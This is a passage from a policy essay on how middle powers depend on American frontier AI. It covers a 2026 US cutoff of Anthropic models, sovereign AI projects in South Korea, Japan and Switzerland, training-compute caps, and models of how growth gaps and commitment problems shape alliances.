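Early testing adds little to GDP, but it lets the British government learn in advance what a model can do to its power grid or banks, and it lets British researchers report problems before release. The companies had granted this access voluntarily, and Britain had no right to insist on it. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the arrangement a system of patronage that relied on the goodwill of the companies and, officials now suspected, of the American government.

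Washington dropped the request in October, as *The Telegraph* first reported on October 11. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treated the decision as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits private lobbying by Narayan for the change.

### Denial or coercion?

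The June order looks like denial rather than coercion of foreign governments. It applied to every foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could not have been aimed at a particular government's policies. Officials expected any relaxation to be global and rejected the idea of favors for allies, whereas a government using access as leverage would grant favors in return for concessions. The published conditions for lifting the controls all applied to Anthropic, so if Washington was pressuring anyone in June, it was probably the company.

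There is no public evidence that Britain, Canada or the EU gave up anything to get Fable and Mythos back. They may have made private promises, but there is some reason to doubt that Britain traded its views on regulation for access. The day after the October reversal, Narayan was due to warn in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, had also promised to pursue common international safety standards, which Trump opposes.

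Washington's coercion of allies in other disputes has looked quite different. Canada had planned to tax the revenue that large technology companies, most of them American, earned from Canadian users. On June 27, 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over the plan. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed. On August 1, the United States still raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

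In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European NATO allies with tariffs that would last until the United States could buy Greenland from Denmark. Starmer called the threat "completely wrong," according to Ingham, and said it undermined NATO's unity. Trump withdrew it within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general.

| Case | What Washington publicly asked of allies | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
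| Canada's digital tax, June 2025 | Drop the tax | Canada dropped it |
| Greenland tariffs, January 2026 | Let the United States buy Greenland | Trump withdrew the threat without a sale |
| Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic accepted security conditions |
| British model testing, September 2026 | Nothing | Washington dropped its request |

The two kinds of pressure could merge. In December 2025 Washington reportedly suspended a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI, because it wanted progress on trade issues such as food standards. The draft letter on Pax Silica would also have attached a political condition to membership. A "trusted partners" scheme would make access more predictable, but whoever decided who counts as trusted could easily use that decision as leverage. When Fable returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring the model's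 "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). A later official could apply the same test to customers.

An ally may worry more about being denied access than about being coerced. In 2025, Canada could at least see what the United States wanted and decide whether to agree. In June 2026, Britain had already helped to test the model and had asked for access at the highest level, but it had nothing to offer that would have changed the American decision.

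### What control of AI does to a guarantee

NATO's guarantee remained in force throughout, and no official suggested otherwise. But allies judge a promise partly by how the protector acts when its own safety is at stake. Extended deterrence requires Americans to accept some risk to their own cities to protect an ally's cities. In June and again in September, American officials said they wanted to secure American systems first and share the models later.

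A delay of a few weeks in sharing software is far less serious than a refusal to fight, and an ally also benefits if the American networks that would direct its defense are secure. But British hospitals and Polish power stations have the same kinds of flaws. If an enemy had a similar model, allies would be exposed during those weeks while the United States repaired its own systems.

Control of AI also lets the protector take back some of the value of its guarantee. Suppose the guarantee saves an ally 3% of GDP a year and AI from the protector's companies adds 1.5%. An ally with no fallback would accept demands costing up to 1.5% of GDP a year to avoid a permanent cutoff, which would cancel half of the guarantee's value. If AI added 6%, the protector could demand more than the guarantee was worth. A fallback that preserves 89% of the gain, as a year-old model might on routine tasks, would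 lower the most the protector could demand to about 0.17% of GDP in the first case and 0.66% in the second. The protector need not make such a demand, but the ally's finance ministry would have to allow for the possibility.

However, access came back in 18 days, and the economic loss was probably small. If AI adds 1.5% to the EU's $20 trillion GDP, 18 days of that gain is worth about $15 billion. Even if every European user had relied on the two suspended models and had to switch to one a year older, the loss would have been only about $1.6 billion, or less than 0.01% of annual GDP. The actual loss was surely smaller, since most people were using other models. American companies also have a reason to restore service quickly because they depend on foreign customers, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to drop the restrictions.

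Some of that protection was accidental, though. The June order cut off Americans too, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners in time, and this gave the government a strong domestic reason to settle. By June 26 it had found a way to supply Mythos to American organizations alone, and Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to them. As companies get better at checking who their customers are, a cutoff that affects only foreigners will harm the United States less and could last longer. The research firm Gartner, quoted by Axios, warned that the June intervention was the first of its kind and probably not the last. Even a cutoff of eighteen days, though short for an economy, would be long in a military crisis.

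Britain had no frontier model to fall back on in June, so a prior promise not to build one would not have made the cutoff any worse, but it would have limited what Britain could do next. Narayan and Carney both responded to the cutoff by calling for more alternatives. An ally that had agreed not to build frontier AI could have looked for them only among other countries' models or models that trail the frontier.

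Such an ally would have good reason to ask for a published procedure before accepting. Rasser proposes a security review agency with its own legal powers, remedies short of a total shutdown, and a path toward recognizing allies' reviews. If Congress created such an agency, it might consider Britain's tests of Fable the next time an American company reports a jailbreak.

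## National AI models built for language, culture and control of data

Britain and Canada wanted alternatives to American AI because they had just lost access to it. Japan, South Korea and Switzerland would have reasons to build their own models even if Washington promised never to interrupt service again. They want AI that works well in their own languages, reflects local norms and history, and handles sensitive data under their own law. Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for AI that a state can develop, run or control under its own law.

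Military protection doesn't help an ally build a model suited to its language and culture or keep control of its data. American troops don't improve a model's Korean, for example. Money helps only if the ally may spend it on a model, which a promise of restraint might forbid. How much these aims conflict with restraint depends on whether they require a frontier model or a smaller one.

### How well do foreign models handle other languages?

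Language models learn from text, and much of the text online is in English. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) estimates that English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, compared with 5.7% for Japanese, 0.84% for Korean and 0.0001% for Fijian. In its tests, 53 models translated the same English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores rose with the logarithm of a language's share of web text (correlation 0.86), which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variation between languages. The gap is narrowing with each round of new models, so foreign models may close it before a national project finishes.

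Little of the gap remains for languages with plenty of text. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on poorly resourced ones. The next-best model on the poorly resourced ones, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5, averaged 64.4. Having to fall back on open-weight models would hurt speakers of small languages much more than speakers of major ones.

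Agents that carry out tasks on websites show a similar pattern. In *LoWAgent* (2026), commercial models did worse in five smaller languages than in English, and open models did much worse. Some of the open models were small, so size may explain part of the difference. Robot-control models had more trouble. In the simulated tests of *Beyond English* (2026), some did hardly better with non-English instructions than with no instructions.

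Language also affects cost, because AI companies charge by the token and many models split Korean into more tokens than necessary. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the South Korean company Upstage, finds that foreign models use 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Upstage's model for the same Korean text. That extra cost is small compared with the twentyfold price difference between some open-weight and closed models.

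Upstage built Solar Open 2 with government support to be strong in Korean. The company tested it against foreign models on nine Korean benchmarks, including these:

| Korean test | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and culture (CLIcK) | 90.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 53.5 |
| Law (KBL) | 75.5 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| Office work (Ko-GDPval) | 86.8 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 68.3 |
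| Average of all nine | 85.4 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 69.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose Chinese open-weight model, came within half a point of Solar Open 2 across nine tests. Upstage, which developed Solar Open 2, wrote three of those tests, and on the six public ones Solar Open 2's lead shrinks to about a third of a point. The comparison leaves out the most capable American models. More than 80% of Solar Open 2's main training data was in English, so even a national model gets much of its ability from foreign text.

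South Koreans can therefore use AI that works well in Korean without a frontier model of their own, and perhaps without a national model at all. Smaller languages lack training text, and training a bigger model at home does not create more of it. In 2023, volunteers from Iceland, which has no army and relies on its NATO allies for defense, helped OpenAI improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Iceland did not have to build a model, but it depends on OpenAI to continue the work.

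### Whose norms do the answers reflect?

A model fluent in Korean can still give answers that reflect American values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers to survey questions about values with those of people around the world. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A one-line instruction to answer as a person from a particular country brought the newer models' answers closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries.

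Upstage compared Solar Open 2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a blind test over 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar won 44.1% of the turns and lost 26.6%. Its lead was widest on alignment, honesty and safety, and the two models were about even on usability. Upstage says the right answer in the first three categories often depends on Korean norms, such as which perspective to take on a contested Korean issue or which requests count as harmful.

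The developer tested its own product against a single Chinese model, so the result is weak evidence about American models. Still, the difference was much larger than on the nine benchmarks, most of which test knowledge and reasoning. A foreign model may know Korean history about as well as a Korean model does but handle a dispute about that history differently.

Some of these disputes have no neutral answer. South Korea and Japan both claim the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, and a model that satisfies one government will annoy the other. A national model could also reflect the views of the government that paid for it more than those of the public.

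Developers shape much of this behavior late in training, when they teach a model how to respond. This stage usually costs far less than the initial training, and anyone with the skills and some chips can do it to an open-weight model. The Tokyo company Sakana AI has adapted models from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese language, culture and business under the name Namazu. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company is now training its own model for factories, government offices and defense agencies. Sakana's chief executive described this as the last step in becoming a "full-stack company," so commercial ambition is part of the reason.

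### Data under American law

Japan's government is funding a consortium called Noetra to build a national model. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, warned that companies relying on foreign AI models might unintentionally send confidential information abroad, according to Asia Times. Keeping the data on a server in Japan reduces this risk, but the data is still within reach of American law if an American company runs the server.

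Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or similar order can require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, counts this as one way a state can gain leverage from the AI supply chain. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened. A company can challenge an order, but an ally's hospital or tax office may not want an American court to settle the matter.

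Hosting a data center does not solve this problem if American companies own it, and they will own most of the planned capacity in Abu Dhabi. A Japanese hospital could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers or those of a Japanese cloud company. The model could even come from the United States or China, because its developer would never receive the patients' records.

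Control of data therefore requires chips, engineers and a good enough model. It conflicts with restraint only when that model has to be at the frontier. If the best models run only on American companies' servers, an organization that can't send its data to those companies has to accept a weaker model.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. That August it chose five teams and promised them a combined 200 billion won (roughly $150 million) in chips, data and other support, as reported in The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The science ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages. It also spent about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 chips for wider use, according to the OECD.

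The rules excluded models that a company had only adapted from foreign ones. In January 2026 this rule disqualified Naver Cloud, part of the country's best-known internet company. Its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to turn images and other inputs into numbers, and Naver had kept the component's trained parameters. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains that the ministry expected teams to reset such parameters and retrain them.

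Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor quoted in Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, argued that Korea needs the right to modify and operate a model independently, regardless of who first trained it. For language and data control he is probably right, and his standard would be much cheaper to meet. The ministry's rule makes more sense if Korea also wants engineers who can train a model from scratch, whom it would need if foreign developers stopped publishing their models.

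In August the ministry cut the startup Motif Technologies, even though its model had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of AI performance. Motif scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry ranked Motif's model tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, while expert reviews counted for 35 and users' evaluations for 25. A vice minister explained that Motif did somewhat worse on usability and practical application (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). The government chose usefulness over raw capability, which is reasonable for public services but odd for a project that aims to reach 95% of frontier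 performance.

The government has since separated the two goals. From March 2027 it plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a frontier AI program, more than twenty times the first round of support for the five teams. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest would buy training data. Companies would match the government's investment. Even this program aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, not necessarily with the best American ones. The original competition will continue, but with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

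Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon defended this division by saying that industrial AI does not always have to be "a massive frontier model" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). He also warned that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could widen greatly. Fear of losing access to foreign models has sped up South Korea's work on AI for cybersecurity, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026).

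Some experts doubt that both programs can last. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Seong-yeob Lee of Korea University says that companies and public agencies would probably use a Korean frontier model instead of the national one if both existed. The same reasoning applies to foreign frontier models, which many South Koreans can already use.

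### Japan's Noetra and Switzerland's Apertus

Noetra has a larger budget than South Korea's program but no results yet. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* reports that the Japanese government has promised up to ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) over five years, including ¥387.3 billion this fiscal year. Forty-four companies and organizations, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, have also invested.

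According to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, the Noetra consortium will start with a reasoning model that understands Japanese well. It plans a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and AI that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. The main purpose is to run robots and other machines, so Noetra is as much an industrial project as a cultural one. Japanese factories have decades of data about how machines behave, which foreign AI companies cannot collect from the web.

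Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in a data center due to open in June 2028. Nvidia says Japanese developers will get the models' trained parameters alongside its own software. The market research firm IDC calls this "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence" in *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026). Even if the data stays in Japan and the model is Japanese, Washington could require a license for the chips, as it did for Singapore in November 2026, though chips already installed would keep working.

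Switzerland has built a cheaper AI model with more modest aims. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open-weight model in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them not in English. The data covers more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, a national language with tens of thousands of speakers. They also published the training methods, so outsiders can check what went into the model. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, but a Swiss canton can run it on its own computers.

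### Is full self-reliance possible?

Critics of sovereign AI say that no country can make everything it needs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) quotes an earlier Brookings report that calls doing so "structurally infeasible" for almost any country, because a few places dominate the supply of minerals, chips, computing and other inputs. Liu goes further and calls total self-reliance "an illusion and unachievable." Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Noetra's promised ¥1 trillion, which covers five years, is less than 1% of that one-year total.

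This is a convincing case against trying to own the whole supply chain, but few of the projects attempt that. Noetra, for example, openly buys Nvidia's chips. An episode Liu mentions also supports limited self-reliance. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers. The dispute damaged a useful trading relationship, as Liu says, but it left South Korea less exposed to future restrictions.

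The critics still see options for middle powers. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty," in which these countries keep control of the most important layers and accept dependence elsewhere. They would share the cost of large training runs, adapt a foreign open-weight model whenever that is safe and cheap, and concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where a buyer may care more about whose law applies than about price. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also describes dependence on the United States and China as unavoidable. It recommends specializing, aligning with one of the two, sharing sovereignty with other countries or hedging among suppliers.

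Brookings warns that Washington might use chip licenses, trade measures or pressure through "security relationships" to resist even a modest joint effort. An ally could then have reason to drop a national model to protect its security guarantee, even though the model would not weaken the alliance.

### What restraint would leave alone

A limit on frontier building would leave most of these projects alone if it set the threshold sensibly. Suppose an agreement capped the computation used to train a model at 10^25 operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for every token and every parameter the model uses to process it. Solar Open 2 uses only 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 12 trillion tokens:

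- Solar Open 2: 6 × 15 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^24
- Apertus: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

Both are below the cap, although later stages of training add to these totals. Developers could also keep improving their models without exceeding the cap. In a small-scale test, Upstage's new design needed 210 billion tokens to reach the same score on a standard exam that its old design reached with 671 billion.

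A cap on chips would do more damage. If each of the 10,000 chips in South Korea's frontier program performed 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, they would reach 10^25 operations in about six days. The same chips could spend years running a modest Korean model for hospitals and tax offices. An agreement that let South Korea keep them would need inspectors who could tell whether it was training a frontier model or running a modest one, and giving inspectors that much access might raise concerns about confidential data.

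Restraint would therefore still allow models that handle Korean better, follow local norms and keep data under Korean law, but it would end the frontier program. Lee reports that Bae justified that program partly by the need to respond to cybersecurity threats. An adapted older model may not meet that need.

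## How a growth gap becomes a military gap

An ally that gives up building frontier AI may lose military strength along with income. If so, its security guarantee has to cover a bigger weakness each year, and the protector may have less and less reason to honor it. How much this matters depends on how fast economic growth turns into weapons, and on whether the ally is falling behind its enemies, its protector or both.

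### From a smaller economy to a weaker defense

The most direct loss is tax revenue. A country that spends 3% of GDP on defense and ends up 10% poorer than it would have been must cut its forces by a tenth or take the money from something else. Japan is an example of how large this effect can become. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a debate about a book on how technology changes the balance of power. In it, David Kang calculates that Japan's economy grew by 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019, reaching $6.2 trillion, and that 3% growth would have brought it close to $11 trillion. At 1% of GDP, Japan's defense budget would then have been about $110 billion instead of $62 billion, with no change in policy.

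A shrinking military budget hurts research disproportionately, because designing a fighter costs much the same whether a country buys 50 or 500, and an incomplete design is useless. The country then has to share the cost with partners or buy foreign designs.

Slower growth can also delay a military's use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed almost everything an army did, and predicts that uses such as image recognition will help militaries that are already wealthy. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that such technologies affect armed forces broadly but after a delay, and help militaries most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. An ally that only used AI would have engineers who could apply it, but few who could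 train a model for its own forces if no foreign company would supply one.

Finally, a poorer ally has less to offer its protector, because it can field fewer troops, buy fewer weapons and contribute less industrial capacity. But some of what an ally offers does not depend on its wealth, such as Iceland's position in the North Atlantic, which is as useful to NATO as ever.

### Two equal economies

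Suppose two countries have economies of the same size and each spends 3% of GDP on its armed forces. If one grows at rate *g* and the other at rate *h*, the ratio of their budgets after *t* years is

((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*))^*t*.

If two countries start with equal economies and spend the same share on defense, but one grows 5% a year and the other 2%, the faster-growing country will spend twice as much on its military after about 24 years. If it grows 20% a year, that takes a little over 4 years. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* puts growth in income per person in the richest countries since 1900 at roughly 2% a year. It defines "explosive" growth as world growth above 30% a year.

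Military budgets overstate how quickly the balance of forces changes, because ships and tanks last for decades. The table therefore also shows when one country would have twice as much equipment as the other. This assumes that each country's equipment is what it bought in the last 20 years, and that both grew at 2% a year before their growth rates diverged. The last column gives the share of GDP the slower-growing country would have to spend on its military in year 10 to match the faster one's budget.

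| Growth rates | Budgets reach 2:1 | Equipment reaches 2:1 | Matching budget in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 2% | 142 years | 151 years | 3.2% of GDP |
| 5% and 2% | 24 years | 32 years | 4.0% of GDP |
| 20% and 2% | 4.3 years | 10 years | 15.2% of GDP |

The half-point gap in the top row is close to what most economists expect AI to add to growth, and a country could make up for it with slightly higher taxes. NATO members have changed their defense budgets by much more than that in the past decade. In the bottom row, no realistic tax increase would be enough, because by year 20 the slower country would have to spend 77% of its GDP on defense to keep up.

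If the slower country bought AI from abroad and kept 90% of the extra growth, it would grow at 18.2% a year while the other grew at 20%. It would then take 46 years for the faster country's budget to become twice the slower country's.

The equipment column also counts a fighter bought 15 years ago as still having some military value. If AI leads to new kinds of weapons that easily defeat old ones, the stock of old weapons is much less of a cushion, and the budget column is the better guide.

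### Falling behind a rival or a protector

These calculations apply to any two countries, but falling behind a rival increases an ally's need for protection. By Kang's figures, China's economy grew by 9.5% a year over the same three decades, so its size relative to Japan's increased about tenfold. Japan responded by raising its defense spending and relying more on the United States.

A guarantee can cover that kind of gap. If the protector grows as fast as the rival, it can roughly maintain the balance between the two sides, even though the ally contributes less and less.

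The guarantee does not solve the separate problem of falling behind the protector. Suppose an ally supplies 10% of the alliance's military spending. After ten years in which the protector grows at 20% a year and the ally at 2%, the ally supplies about 2%. Losing the ally would then make little difference to the protector. Reed (2026) describes Leicht's worry that a dominant power might then want land, a base or a resource from an ally, and that an ally with no economic leverage could do very little to resist. The Greenland dispute has made this easier to imagine.

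A protector that grows much richer might still keep its promise out of friendship or habit, because breaking it would save so little. If defending the ally costs the protector 0.5% of its GDP now and the cost stays the same, it will be only 0.08% after ten years of growth at 20% a year. But the cost stays the same only if the rival stagnates along with the ally. A rival growing at 20% would make defending the ally far more expensive, just when the ally was contributing least.

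### Why the stronger partner cannot easily bind itself

An ally could try to get its protector to promise, before the gap opens, to share the gains and keep the guarantee. This runs into a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the reason and the power to break it. Fearon used this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why states sometimes fight even when both would prefer a peaceful settlement.

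Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when such bargains fail. Two parties are dividing a stream of benefits. Each could use force, or some other costly means, to lock in a share for itself. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what each could lock in from time *t* onward, *B* the total to be divided, and *δ* the weight they put on the next period. If party 1 is growing stronger, the bargain fails when

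*δM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

Two parties gain a surplus by cooperating instead of each locking in its own share. If party 1's power grows by more than this surplus in one period, party 1 cannot credibly promise enough to make party 2 wait.

Powell wrote mainly about war, but the same mechanism appears in his examples of coups and of officials who try to protect a policy from their successors. Allies would not fight each other over AI, but an ally can lock in a share by refusing the deal and building its own frontier models.

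Suppose an ally and its protector could gain 100 a year from AI for ten years by cooperating. If they build separately, they duplicate work, and the ally gets 30 a year while the protector gets 50. Both would do better if the ally stopped building and received 40 of the 100 each year. But suppose that after one year of restraint the ally can no longer restart, and the protector could get 90 a year without it. From then on, the protector has no reason to give the ally more than 10 a year. Even if the protector handed over the whole first year's gain, the ally would receive only 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 over the ten years. The ally would get 300 by building its own AI, so it should refuse the deal.

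Powell's condition leads to the same conclusion if both parties value every year equally. The amount the protector can secure alone rises by 310, from 500 to 810, which is more than the 200 surplus from cooperation.

The example depends heavily on the ally being unable to restart. Leicht's estimates suggest that restarting would at least be very expensive. In the interview with Reed, he puts the cost of a frontier model built jointly by allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. If that rate continued, five years of restraint would triple the price. The project would also need about 3 million advanced American chips and, at least at first, American coding tools, both of which the United States could withhold. An ally's threat to resume building could therefore have little force when the ally needed it.

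Fearon (1996) studies a closely related case in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Two states bargain over territory, and whichever holds more is more likely to win a war. A state that gives up territory therefore bargains from a weaker position later. Frontier AI resembles territory in this way, since it produces both income and military power.

In Fearon's model, the two states usually avoid war. The stronger state makes a series of small demands, each just small enough that the weaker state prefers giving in to fighting. The long-run result depends on how much a small advantage in resources affects the odds of winning a war. Suppose one side holds 60% of the resources. If that gives it a 70% chance of winning, the weaker side eventually loses nearly everything. If that gives it only a 55% chance, the concessions stop at a fairly even division.

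This implies that the protector might demand more from an ally without ever openly breaking its promise. It could ask for a larger payment for bases, then a trade concession, then support in an unrelated dispute, and at each step the ally would lose less by agreeing than by refusing.

In the model, war can occur when power shifts suddenly rather than gradually, as when an army gains control of a mountain pass. If some level of AI gave its owner a sudden and decisive advantage, the ally would have reason to refuse a deal before the protector reached that level.

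A protector that mistreats one ally alarms the others, so concern for its reputation restrains it as long as it needs them. Forethought's essay for middle powers warns that allies lose leverage the longer they wait to use it, and that a United States with superintelligence might be able to dominate without their support. Reputation would restrain it least in that scenario, which is the one its allies fear most.

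### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The American government expects countries to diverge. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing nations pulled away from the rest of the world, and says the administration is preparing for "American AI dominance." That earlier divergence was large but slow. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A growth gap of only 0.7 percentage points a year produces that change over two centuries.

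Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers something much faster. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that AI able to do both mental and physical work would change this because, as in the GATE model, a country could reinvest its output in more AI workers, and also in robots, so the growth rate would itself keep rising. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly. It illustrates the idea with the formula

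*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

in which *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is a constant. An economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output, so larger economies grow faster. Take *k* = 0.02 and two economies of size 1 and 2, which start out growing at 2% and 4%. After 20 years they have reached 1.7 and 10, and after 24 years 1.9 and 50. The formula makes the larger one infinite in year 25, so it can only describe a period before physical limits take over.

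This version has no trade and no copying of technology. Adding trade changes the condition for dominance, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the United States could get there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is 200%, so the comparison only makes sense for the ratio between one country's output and everyone else's.)

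No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could produce advanced chips on its own. Forethought considers a hypothetical in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. It thinks a leader whose economy was doubling every year or faster might accept that loss because it would recover so soon.

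The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to make discoveries, while followers can buy a product and take it apart, train their own models on the leader's outputs, or steal the plans. American AI would also direct workers in foreign factories, and the robots that German workers built would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

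On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disagrees, arguing that technology would leak much less once AI ran the leading companies. No human employee would know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or recruit. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. This seems plausible for secrets about how to build AI, but less so for the products AI helps to design, since a customer can still take apart a robot.

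Forethought considers a coalition of the United States and its allies the most likely group to try to outgrow the rest of the world, by extending existing chip controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. An ally inside that coalition would do well at first. But the members with just over half of the coalition's output could then exclude the others and outgrow them in the same way. Forethought thinks a shared commitment to democracy might prevent this. An ally that had stopped building AI would depend on that commitment, because it would be among the easiest members to exclude.

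Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states will threaten to use cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers to sabotage any project that might give one country a monopoly on power. If this is right, runaway growth is less likely, but an ally could be caught in a conflict over a project it had no share in.

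### Does wealth win wars?

Rich countries often fight badly. According to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, Saudi Arabia had the world's fourth-largest defense budget and mobilized 150,000 troops and 170 strike aircraft against the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis had about 30,000 fighters and no air force, yet they now govern northern Yemen. IGCC finds the same pattern in other states that depend on oil and gas, from Libya to Russia.

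These failures are good evidence against judging military strength by budget alone. They are weaker evidence about AI, because oil money can reach a government without the country developing much industry or engineering skill. In his contribution to Drezner and colleagues, Ding endorses a measure of national power that takes this into account. The measure, developed by the political scientist Michael Beckley, combines total GDP with GDP per person, since a poor country with many people has to spend much of its income supporting them. If the measure multiplies the two, a country with the same population as its rival but half the GDP has only a quarter of the power. On that basis, the budget ratios in the table understate the damage from slow growth.

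The Houthis also had the advantage of defending difficult terrain at home. An ally with mountains, surrounding sea or a population willing to resist might hold out against a much richer enemy. It would have more trouble protecting its power grid from cyberattacks or its shipping from drones, because better technology matters more there.

### Ding's case for adoption

Ding's own book is the best argument that an ally can stay strong without building frontier AI. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, summarizes its central claim that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies across many sectors rather than by dominating a few new industries. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers who could put machines to use. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine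 tools and standardized parts through its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies used computers more widely and became more productive in the 1990s.

In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang 2025), Ding said he had focused on the education and training that spread these skills. An ally that had promised not to build frontier AI could still train more engineers. If Ding is right, that might do more for its defense than a national model that few companies used.

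His cases are less reassuring when applied to AI. A factory that had bought an American machine tool could keep using it, but a supplier can withdraw a hosted AI model. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who review the book alongside Kang, ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could create such bottlenecks, and whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread.

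The other feature is that, in Ding's history, a new technology takes decades to raise productivity across an economy. Drezner complains that this is too slow to be useful to politicians, but it gives an ally decades to catch up with whoever invented the technology. The American advantage over Japan appeared years after both countries had computers. If AI spreads through the economy in five years instead of fifty, an ally that starts late has much less time to recover.

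### When a lead matters

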